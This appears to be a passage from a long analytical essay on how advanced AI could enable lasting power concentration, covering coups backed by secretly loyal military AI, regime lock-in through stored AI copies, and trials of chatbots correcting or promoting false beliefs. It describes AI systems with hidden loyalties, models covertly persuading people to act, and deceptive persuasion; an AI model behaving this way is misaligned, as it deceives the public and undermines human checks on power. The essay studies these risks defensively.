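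Davidson's account of ordinary coups partly answers this. In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *46*, he draws on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup depends on making everyone in the armed forces expect it to succeed. Soldiers don't want to fight their own colleagues, so they side with whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the generals support them. They can also gather the senior officers and tell them that all of them have already agreed, so that no one dares to speak up.

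A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the other soldiers would prefer the old government, because none of them knows what the others think. Davidson argues that the same could hold for machines. If 10% of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. A group with only a few automated units would therefore still benefit from passivity, although passivity among officers and machines would matter more than passivity among civilians.

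A group that has seized power also has to keep it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* counts a case as extreme only if AI helps someone acquire power, they use that power to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction was so widespread. It couldn't run the country well without people who no longer wanted to cooperate. But he adds that very powerful AI might replace those people, which would let a future junta ignore them.

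The objection therefore refutes the claim that a takeover requires a passive public. Passivity could still do harm, however, because no group has such forces yet. A group would need budgets, contracts, factories and laws to get them, and legislators, voters and soldiers could refuse some of these while refusing could still make a difference. The exception is a group that could build its forces in secret and very quickly, which Hadshar thinks would take a very large and sudden jump in AI capabilities.

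### Courts, journalists and rival elites

The work of restraining a president falls mostly to judges, generals, newspapers, unions and opposition parties rather than ordinary citizens. Rich people who stand to lose from someone else's takeover can fund that work. If these groups stay alert, it may hardly matter that everyone else is passive, and Berelson and his colleagues would probably have agreed.

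Hadshar accepts much of this. She told 80,000 Hours that narrower groups are probably more important checks on power than the public as a whole, and that it may be more useful to ask how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information in ten or twenty years. But such groups can be passive too. Wars, unemployment and arguments about AI rights could distract them as easily as anyone else, and they might be easier to buy off. If AI brings enormous returns to capital, people who own some of it could become far richer while losing their political influence, and Hadshar worries that many would accept that trade.

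In *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a deliberately one-sided note from April 2026, Hadshar argues that courts and legislatures respond to public opinion. Judges are more likely to stand up to a president if everyone can see that he is seizing power, and Congress is more likely to fund its own oversight of him. Would-be autocrats who rely on winning a referendum or a legislative majority also need voters to misunderstand their own interests.

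Alert elites can make up for a passive public only if their willingness to resist doesn't depend on public support. Suppose elites have a 50% chance of stopping a power grab, independently of the public. Using the same illustrative numbers as before, with public leverage at 0.8, a fall in willingness from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the power grab's chance of success by only 12 points, from 26% to 38%. But if public passivity also discourages judges and rival politicians, and their own chance of stopping the power grab falls to 30%, its chance of success rises to 53%.

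Elites who do act may also protect only themselves. A rival company might expose Apex's merger to get its own seat on the council. Hadshar admits that a sufficiently powerful executive could present the change as already done, or collude with private companies, even if most people understood what was happening. Still, the objection narrows the worry, because it may be enough to convince a few hundred judges, editors and officials that power is slipping away, and they are easier to reach than a whole population.

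### If people get angry instead

Losing a job can make people angry rather than comfortable. If AI replaced millions of workers before governments had arranged other incomes, people might riot, which could give a government a reason to expand surveillance and limit protest. Some of this already happens without mass unemployment. Chinese local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest, and Chenoweth found that violence at the edges of a movement gave governments an excuse for harsher repression.

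In this case, willingness to resist rises while leverage falls. In the model, a public with willingness of 0.9 and leverage of 0.1 has a 9% chance of resisting effectively, while a much more passive public, with willingness of 0.3 and leverage of 0.8, has a 24% chance. Rulers would therefore have less to fear from the angry public, even though it would worry a visitor far more.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that the threat of unrest normally forces a state to consider what people want, and that AI surveillance would weaken this threat. Human soldiers can still obstruct repression. Davidson notes that Donald Trump met some resistance from the American military when he sought its help against protests. A government that fears unrest therefore has a further reason to automate its forces, and would find the expense easier to justify after riots.

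Unrest could also come early enough to help. Qureshi suggested that AI might replace office work long before manual work, and Hadshar agreed that manual workers could become more valuable for a time. They could use that leverage to demand better institutions before machines replaced them too. But the people with the most leverage might not be the angriest. Suppose half the population are former office workers with willingness of 0.9 and leverage of 0.1, and half are well-paid electricians and drivers with willingness of 0.3 and leverage of 0.8. If each half resists separately and counts equally, the average chance of effective resistance is 16.5%. Multiplying the whole population's average willingness by its average leverage would give 27%, which is too high because the more willing half has less leverage. The office workers would need to persuade the electricians and drivers to strike on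 their behalf.

A government could use both comfort and repression, paying most people and arresting those who still objected. Whether people experienced comfort or repression might also depend on where they lived. Hadshar expects rich countries to share at least some of the gains from AI, but doubts that they would send much to poor ones. Governments with no AI companies to tax would have less to offer their unemployed, but might still be able to buy surveillance systems.

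## Would a comfortable but powerless population be a catastrophe?

Suppose a small group gains lasting control of a country or the whole world and uses it gently. Everyone has a good home, excellent doctors and plenty to do, but nobody outside the group can change any important decision. Most people living there might not consider this a catastrophe. Some philosophers would disagree, because they count what humanity could have achieved as well as what people suffer.

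### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development (*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, 2013). This includes what he calls flawed realisation, in which humanity develops nearly the best technology possible but ends up in a state that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". By "dismally" he means that people achieve only a small part of the value they could have achieved, and by "irremediably" that nobody can feasibly fix it. The inhabitants could still be happy, and one of his examples is a future full of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient.

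Bostrom's figures show how a contented society could fall far short of its potential. A population of a billion that lasted another billion years on Earth would live 10¹⁸ years in total, while he estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of life. If the value of good lives simply adds up, as he assumes for the sake of argument, a regime that kept humanity on Earth would achieve about one part in 10¹⁶ of what was possible, however happy its people were. A regime that settled other galaxies with happy, powerless people might lose very little. On this calculation, powerlessness matters only because of what the rulers do with the future, unless having no say is bad in itself.

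In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". A comfortable society fits this description less easily than it fits Bostrom's, since life there would not seem terrible.

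Ord divides lasting dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. EA Forum's *Dystopia*, an encyclopedia entry, illustrates the kind nobody wants with a story by the blogger Scott Alexander. In it, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. They all hate the system, but whoever stops first will die. In an enforced dystopia, a few people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people want to live as they do. Ord's examples include a society that gives up new technology for good, and so eventually dies in a natural disaster, and one that never recognises a serious injustice it is committing.

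A pacified society would usually be a desired dystopia, if it was a dystopia at all. Huxley's World State and Hadshar's country of well-paid voters are both examples, although the World State also exiles the few who object. If people lost their leverage but still hated their rulers, the dystopia would be enforced. If competition between companies and states produced a world that even the rulers disliked, nobody would want it.

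In each of Ord's desired dystopias, people have made a terrible mistake and will never correct it. None of these worlds is bad merely because its people are powerless. Whether a world counts as a dystopia also depends heavily on one's moral theory, and by some standards even a flourishing democracy could be one. The EA Forum entry points out that a classical utilitarian might call it a dystopia if everyone lived forever like the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because so much more happiness was possible.

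### Lasting harm and severe harm

A regime can be terrible without lasting. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for under four years and killed about a quarter of its people. Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if it leaves humanity much more likely to decline into extinction than to fulfil its potential, though it needn't last millions of years. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes him calling a dystopia "a dark age in our story" if our chances are still good when it ends.

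People living just after a takeover couldn't be sure whether it was permanent. Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that if "existential catastrophe" refers to value actually lost, even a takeover that looks permanent may turn out not to be one. She therefore also considers definitions based on expected loss. Suppose a takeover has a 30% chance of being permanent, and permanence would destroy 90% of the future's value. The expected loss on the first day is then 27% of the future's value, even if the regime collapses a year later.

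### Why dictatorships have ended

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the survival of totalitarian regimes depends mainly on succession. Stalin's successors killed far fewer people than he had, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. According to extracts that Econlib (2005) published before the book appeared, such regimes fall behind their rivals if they shut out the rest of the world, but if they don't, their future leaders see how much better other people live and lose faith in the system.

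Caplan was blunter in a post for Econlib (2010), writing that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power". He thought Stalin would have murdered a few million people and stayed in office. Nobody can test that claim, and it leaves out the economy. Soviet growth had nearly stopped by the 1980s, and the price of oil, the country's main export, fell by more than half in 1986. But economic failure doesn't always bring down a dictatorship. North Korea's regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

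Foreign armies have ended some of the worst regimes, including Hitler's and the Khmer Rouge's, but most dictators have more to fear from their colleagues. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about a tenth.

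### How AI could make a regime last

Automated soldiers and officials could protect a ruler from coups as well as revolts. A large enough lead in AI might let one state defeat its rivals or frighten them into obedience. Its leaders would then have no richer neighbour to envy. An automated economy could keep growing even if nobody worked hard or believed in the system, although bad planning could still ruin it.

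Succession is a harder problem. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who ruled Kazakhstan for nearly three decades, spent millions in public money on research into longer life. According to 80,000 Hours, the research reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. Even a drug that worked would not prevent coups. An AI system could instead keep pursuing a ruler's goals after his death.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as humans could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. A constitution relies on later generations to interpret it, and they may not want what its founders wanted. A regime could instead store AI systems that understood what the founders meant and consult an unaltered copy whenever a new question arose. Other systems would do the daily work, and the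 regime could regularly compare them with the stored copies and replace any whose goals had drifted.

Computers can store information this reliably because they correct errors. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1% chance per century of getting a particular digit wrong, independently of the others. With three copies, a majority vote gets that digit wrong about 0.03% of the time, and with five copies about 0.001%. Each check also repairs the faulty copies, so errors don't build up.

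Finnveden and colleagues assume that designers can make an AI system's goals match the founders', and that nobody outside the regime is strong enough to interfere. If both assumptions hold, their answer to the succession problem is convincing. But error correction would also preserve a badly specified goal, so the founders might end up with a permanent regime they never wanted.

### Reasons to doubt that it would last

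A regime can rule permanently only if its risk of collapse becomes extremely small. If it has a 1% chance of falling in each century, it has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand, and almost no chance of lasting a hundred thousand. Bostrom makes a similar point about civilisations stuck at one level of technology: the more time passes, the more likely they are to have broken out of it or collapsed.

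*Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, an EA Forum post by an evolutionary psychologist, argues that oppressed people would evolve over thousands of generations, as those with traits that helped them evade control had more children. An AI with fixed goals would be too rigid to keep up, while one that could rewrite its own goals would not preserve the regime's. Commenters replied that technology changes much faster than genes, that a government might breed people to be docile, and that animals' bodies have kept their own cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, except in cancer. The psychologist also overlooks a third kind of AI, one that changes its methods but keeps its goals, as a chess program can learn new openings while its goal remains checkmate.

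Comfort might undermine the rulers. Brin (2014) quotes a passage from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in which a forbidden book argues that a small ruling caste could not last if everyone enjoyed leisure and security. People no longer stupefied by poverty would learn to think for themselves, realise that their rulers served no purpose and get rid of them. This is a good reason to doubt that comfort leads to obedience, but people also need leverage to remove their rulers. In a fully automated state, they might not have enough, even if they realised that their rulers served no purpose.

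Estimates of the danger are little more than guesses. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and raised it to 25% if only one remained. 80,000 Hours estimated a chance of about 0.3% that somebody will establish permanent rule in roughly the next century. It multiplied a 25% chance that such rule becomes technically possible, a 25% chance that somebody tries it and a 5% chance that they succeed.

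That chance of success is low partly because totalitarianism would be so awful that people would fight hard to prevent it. They might not fight a comfortable regime as hard. If weaker resistance raised the chance of success from 5% to 20%, the total would be 1.25%, four times as high. The regimes most likely to last may therefore be the least unpleasant to live under.

### The case that little would be lost

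More than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours. Many of them have no political power to lose. If AI made the world so rich that everyone could live better than today's billionaires, a ruler who let them do so would greatly improve most people's lives. A single power might also end wars between great powers and keep biological weapons out of terrorists' hands.

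Rulers might become less brutal once they were secure. Dictators often jail critics because they fear losing power, and a ruler whom nobody could remove would not have that fear. 80,000 Hours mentions this argument but doesn't find it compelling, since rulers can also be cruel out of spite or fanaticism. Caplan's history also casts doubt on it, because he argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A secure ruler with that ambition would have no reason to stop, though one who only wanted a quiet, luxurious life might leave everyone alone.

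Even some people who worry about AI accept that losing control could turn out well. In its profile of gradual disempowerment, the problem Kulveit and colleagues described, 80,000 Hours imagines people flourishing in a society run expertly by benevolent AI systems, and says this could look like utopia.

### Happiness that someone else arranged

One reply is that manufactured contentment may not be worth much. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in a tank would feel as if she were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do these things, not just feel as if they had. If he was right, a good life requires more than pleasant experiences.

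People's answers depend on which life they think they already have. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along. 46% wanted to stay in it when told nothing about their real lives, compared with 87% when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail. Some of the reluctance to plug in therefore seems to be a preference for the familiar.

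Nozick's machine is also a poor model of a comfortable country, where people's friends, children and novels would be real. People there might be wrong only about who governed them and why. That would be a loss if they care about understanding their own society, but they would still have most of what they value.

Their wishes may be weaker evidence of a good life than their friendships. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described how people stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have used the idea to argue that a very poor woman's satisfaction with her life doesn't show that she has enough.

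Such preferences are a problem for one way of measuring catastrophe. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), counted people as irreversibly crippled if something radically reduced their potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". By this measure, a government that taught its people to aspire to very little could do them less harm than one that didn't change their aspirations.

But circumstances shape everybody's wishes, and a philosopher who dismisses other people's contentment can sound like one of Kant's guardians. A fairer test is whether people would still want the same life after learning how they came to want it and trying a real alternative. The Beijing students whom Chen and Yang paid to read uncensored news had roughly that chance. Nearly a quarter then paid to keep their access, so their earlier indifference wasn't a considered choice. The rest didn't pay, so plenty of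 people might look at the alternative and decide they were happy as they were.

### Living under a kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave whose master is kind can do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. On this view, the people of a comfortable dictatorship lose their freedom when they lose the power to check their rulers, whether or not anyone mistreats them.

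Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master almost certainly won't interfere, the slave has most of the freedom he would have without a master. Unlike theirs, Pettit's view explains why people who live by another's favour tend to flatter him and watch what they say. Their relationship with him is degrading even while he is in a good mood.

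Pettit gives a strong reason to call such a society unjust, but it is much harder to show that the society has lost nearly all its value. Most people in history have lived under rulers they couldn't remove, and few of us would say their lives were therefore worth almost nothing. Domination alone does not make a future "dismally" flawed in Bostrom's sense unless political freedom outweighs everything else combined.

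### Mistakes that nobody can correct

John Stuart Mill gave a more practical reason to fear good rulers. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes he can't be wrong, and that people correct their errors only through experience and open discussion. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that even under a kind and remarkably able despot, people would have no reason to think about public affairs, and their minds and sympathies would shrink. Such a people might go generations without noticing their rulers' mistakes.

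Being able to correct mistakes matters even if the rulers are wise. Suppose they must settle 20 major moral questions and have a 90% chance of being right about each. They have only a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. Their mistakes may last a few decades if people can still change the society's course, but otherwise they last as long as the regime. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Romans' or the Victorians' moral blind spots becoming permanent policy.

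Rulers with excellent AI advisers might make fewer factual errors than any parliament. Moral errors would be harder for advisers to catch, because the victims are often the first to object, and a powerless population could not make anyone listen. Some victims may not be citizens. If some AI systems could suffer, for example, a contented public might live in luxury on their labour and never ask whether they were suffering.

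Democracies make lasting moral mistakes too. Elected legislatures protected slavery for generations, and Bostrom warns that all of humanity could agree on a future and still choose badly. He concludes that people who are unsure what is valuable should preserve their ability to find out and change course. For this reason, Mill's argument is the most persuasive of the four. It doesn't depend on contentment being fake or powerlessness being worse than poverty, and it explains how a pleasant society could lose most of what was possible.

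### Kindness that can stop

Comfortable people would also depend on their rulers staying generous. Someone who seized power may already have been ruthless, and even a well-meaning ruler would face no consequences for breaking a promise. If the chance of a turn to cruelty were just 1% per decade, the chance of it happening at least once in a thousand years would be 63%. By then, people might have neither the experience nor the means to resist.

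Abundance makes it easier to be generous. If keeping everyone in comfort took 1% of economic output, even a selfish ruler might not bother to stop providing it. But he might want the land and energy for something else. The evolutionary psychologist on the EA Forum wondered why rulers with such capable machines would keep a docile population at all, and thought extinction might be the greater danger.

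The stored AI systems that Finnveden and colleagues describe could permanently enforce either a dictator's wishes or a bill of rights. Well-meaning founders could use them to bind themselves and their successors, which would protect people if those in power later had a change of heart. But this would also fix the founders' ideas of kindness in place, making Mill's problem worse unless the guarantee let people revise it.

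### If people can recover

All four replies are weaker if people can start paying attention and change their government, because they can then reconsider their wishes, put their rulers under control and correct old mistakes. A generation of inattentive citizens may get worse laws, more corruption and officials who never admit an error, which is a governance risk like Tocqueville's mild despotism.

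To recover, a passive population would need leverage over its rulers as well as a change of mood. East Germans still had leverage in 1989, but a public that regained its curiosity after machines had taken over the army, the tax office and the ports would not, so it could not reverse what its rulers had done while it was passive.

Even reversible passivity can be catastrophic if the rulers turn cruel before it ends. A regime like the Khmer Rouge with power over hundreds of millions of people could cause one of the worst disasters in history without permanently damaging humanity's prospects. If the rulers stay mild and people can still remove them, passivity leads to bad government but not to catastrophe.

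## How AI could make citizens harder to control

Governments and large companies usually understand laws, budgets and contracts better than the people they deal with, partly because they can pay for lawyers and accountants. AI makes much of this expertise cheap. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Page (2026) argues that this could shift power towards ordinary citizens. A voter who hears a minister say that hospital waiting times have halved could ask an AI agent for the official figures, and for what the minister promised two years ago. Page thinks politicians who expected such checks within minutes would make fewer dubious claims.

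He also expects AI to take over the tedious work of watching what politicians do with public money. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor, a project whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes them.

Easy access to expertise would mostly help people who can't judge or don't bother to check. The dockworker could have a chatbot explain her pension fund's accounts as many times as she liked, and the tax inspector could find the mistake in seconds instead of ten minutes. AI could also help people organise, by drafting and translating leaflets or explaining the rules for calling a strike. But it gives them leverage only if somebody has to respond to what they find, which courts sometimes ensure. Someone who received one of Australia's false Robodebt demands could now ask a chatbot how the welfare office had calculated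 her income and how to appeal.

DoNotPay, an early attempt at cheap legal help, had mixed results. The chatbot launched in Britain in 2015, and its founder said users had overturned 160,000 parking tickets with it by the following summer. The company later advertised a "robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of never testing whether the answers were as good as a real lawyer's, and DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle.

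In Page's bad scenario, the same abilities are used against citizens. In its last years, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people, or roughly one for every 60. An AI-run version could assign an agent to every citizen to read their messages and look for early signs of disloyalty, at a fraction of the cost. Page thinks the good scenario depends on AI models serving the individuals who use them, with competition and transparency limiting how far companies can shape the answers.

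Easy access to expertise also helps people who only pretend to be ordinary citizens. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029 where a secretly funded AI system drafts a citizens' initiative for mass deportation, organises the collection of signatures and floods online forums with posts from invented mothers and retired soldiers. In this scenario, the measure passes with 58% of the vote. Altman values citizens' initiatives as a safety valve for public anger, and fears that AI will make them frequent, hasty and easy to fake. Letters from real citizens would also carry less weight, because once a thousand letters take almost no effort to write, an official has less reason to believe that a thousand people are worried.

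### Do chatbots improve political knowledge?

People already ask chatbots about politics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults taken just after the July 2024 general election. It estimates that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up something relevant to their choice.

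The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then ran a trial with 1,147 people. Each person researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy) with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated their agreement with true and false statements before and after. Among chatbot users, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. Among search engine users, the changes were 0.08 and 0.10, a negligible difference from the chatbot users. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search engine users about 20.

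A second trial, with 1,711 people, compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions told to flatter users or to argue for one side. These instructions made no detectable difference to what people believed. Hackenburg and colleagues found large effects for open persuasion, but people in this trial were looking up facts and chose their own questions, which may have left the model less room to argue.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found similar results in two nationally representative American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, and about as much as people who used Google.

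Some other research measures only whether people feel better informed. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a chatbot for choosing a party typically gave 5 out of 7 when asked whether they now understood the political landscape better. Feeling informed is weak evidence of being informed, especially after talking to a fluent chatbot. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) tested the knowledge of people in the United States and India before and after they discussed policy with a chatbot, and concludes that their engagement and confidence mattered more than the quality of the explanations. If so, chatbots may do least for people who are already passive. Searching with a chatbot can also widen gender gaps in political knowledge, Jaidka and Furniturewala report in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*.

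A chatbot is useful for checking claims only if it keeps rejecting false ones when users repeat them. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which a user kept repeating a false claim. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of the replies affirmed it. Users can be stubborn too. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) found that people's existing beliefs biased their reactions to an automated fact-checker, though less so when they heard it was 97% accurate.

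The trials support a modest version of Page's argument. Chatbots inform people about as well as search engines do, and slightly faster. Two decades of search engines did not stop politicians from lying, so a large change would have to come from people checking claims far more often because chatbots make it easier. The trials didn't measure whether people do.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

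Stronger evidence that AI can correct false beliefs comes from studying conspiracy believers, whom psychologists had generally thought almost impossible to persuade with facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, or about eight minutes. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than among people who chatted about something else. More than a quarter of the believers ended up on the doubtful side of the scale. The effect was just as large two months later, whereas most opinion changes in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy conversations wore off within months.

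The published figures contained errors. In June 2026, the journal *Science* issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan reported that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) corrected their archive, *Data from*, that September, and still found that belief fell by about 20%, now among 2,044 people. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The finding therefore looks sound despite the errors in some of the original numbers.

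In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to test whether believers had deferred to a machine. Such deference would be poor evidence of independent judgement. The table shows the average fall in belief in their first experiment.

| How the AI argued | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| As in the original study | 10.9 |
| After participants learned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
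| In an exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| With instructions to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| With replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the facts made a clear difference, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about six points. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with little trust in it moved by about 11 points. Other experiments also indicate that deference isn't the main cause. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found the effect when people thought they were talking to a human. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots work even though people know they are AI.

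Rumours spread fastest just after a shocking event, when facts are scarce. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In each case, conversations with AI lowered people's belief in the conspiracy theories they had chosen by about 7 points, more than a list of known facts did. After the attack on Trump, the AI relied less on evidence and more on advising patience. Two months later, the people it had talked to were less inclined to see a cover-up in a second attempt on Trump's life. A similar follow-up after Kirk's death found no such effect for a later church shooting.

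Conversations with AI can also shift old political grievances. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed in election fraud. Talking with an AI reduced participants' confidence in their claims about the 2020 election.

Losing a false belief makes someone better informed, but not necessarily harder to control. The conversations about Kirk's death also raised trust in the official explanation by about 5 points. A government with something to hide would benefit from an AI that calmed suspicion within a week. In the 2024 experiments, the AI didn't reduce belief in conspiracies that had actually happened, but the evidence for them had been public for decades, and nobody has such evidence a few days after an event.

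### The same ability can mislead

An AI system that can argue people out of a false belief can also argue them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told an AI to argue for it or against it (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. Ordinary GPT-4o changed belief almost as much in both directions.

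People also preferred the AI that misled them. They thought its arguments were stronger and its information newer, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. They evidently responded to claims that looked factual, whether or not they were true.

The truth had some advantages. When the AI admitted the deception and corrected its false claims, belief fell to nearly 6 points below where it had started. Honest arguments also affected what people said they would share. The share of participants willing to post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by no more than about 9 points with any model after they heard the case for it. That increase could be due to chance. The posts were only drafts, because the researchers did not want anyone to publish them, but the result suggests that people may be less likely to pass on an AI's lies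 than its corrections.

AI can influence what people do as well as what they believe. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models persuaded some people to sign real British petitions without revealing that this was their purpose. That ability could help a tenants' union fill a town hall, or help a government fake popular support.

### Helping people agree

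Some researchers hope AI can help large groups discover what they have in common, which La Boétie's isolated dissenters could not do. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate decisions come from free discussion among equals. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024.

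In one system, each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings, much as in an election, to choose one. The members criticise it and the language model revises it. In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The results held up in an online assembly chosen to represent the British population.

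The participants never spoke to each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether they became better at arguing or organising without the machine. Whoever runs such a mediator would also have some power over the outcome. If it drafts 16 statements and the group would accept any of four, the operator can pick the one he prefers, and everyone will still feel that the group agreed on it.

AI can also give people lighter help and leave the conversation to them. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), an assistant suggested more considerate ways to phrase messages in political arguments between strangers. People could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The conversations went better, and people became more willing to give their opponents a fair hearing, though they didn't change their minds on the policy.

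Taiwan began with simpler software, a website called Pol.is where people vote on each other's statements but can't reply. In 2015 a civic group used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. The site groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that win support across the groups, and the government drew on those statements when it wrote its rules. The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* calls such results very promising. But they depended on the government's willingness to listen.

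Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want to use AI to extend this kind of discussion to far more people. They think AI should summarise thousands of comments, translate them and keep the exchange civil, while people do the thinking. They warn that summaries can lose minority views and that users may prefer agreement to a useful challenge. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would likewise keep language models away from formal decisions.

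Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, goes much further and proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate so that a whole country could return to direct democracy. But this could also make citizens more passive, because someone whose delegate voted perfectly on her behalf for twenty years might have no idea what it had voted for.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a more general objection, that research on improving democracy with AI often relies on unstated assumptions about how democracy works. For example, finding common ground helps people who have misunderstood each other, but tenants may need a rent strike if their landlord already understands their demands and still refuses them.

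### How far researchers have tested the remedies

Whether AI makes people easier or harder to control will depend partly on how companies build it and who can command it. The table lists the main proposals and the evidence so far.

| Measure | Testing so far |
|---|---|
| Give hints, or ask for the user's view first | Trials, but not on political judgement |
| Allow only accurate arguments | One experiment on conspiracy theories |
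| Stop rewarding instant approval alone | Simulations and small studies |
| Write independent judgement into the model's principles | In use, with unclear effects |
| Keep several competing providers | Indirect evidence |
| Audit for political slant | In use, with disputed measures |
| Audit for hidden loyalties | Laboratory exercises |
| Give the public strong models | Mostly a proposal |
| Make government AI follow the law | A proposal |

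### Assistants that leave some work to the user

An assistant could offer hints before answers, as the tutor in the Turkish trial did, or ask what the user thinks before giving its own view. A user who has already written down an answer can compare it with the assistant's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested similar designs with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to decide first or wait for the advice than when the AI explained its suggestions.

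But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who already enjoyed hard thinking benefited most. If a company adopted such a design, customers who dislike mental effort might switch to a rival, and those are the people it would most need to reach. People also don't need a tutorial to find out when the polls close, so a sensible design would require extra effort only for questions of judgement. Researchers have not yet shown that this makes voters harder to fool.

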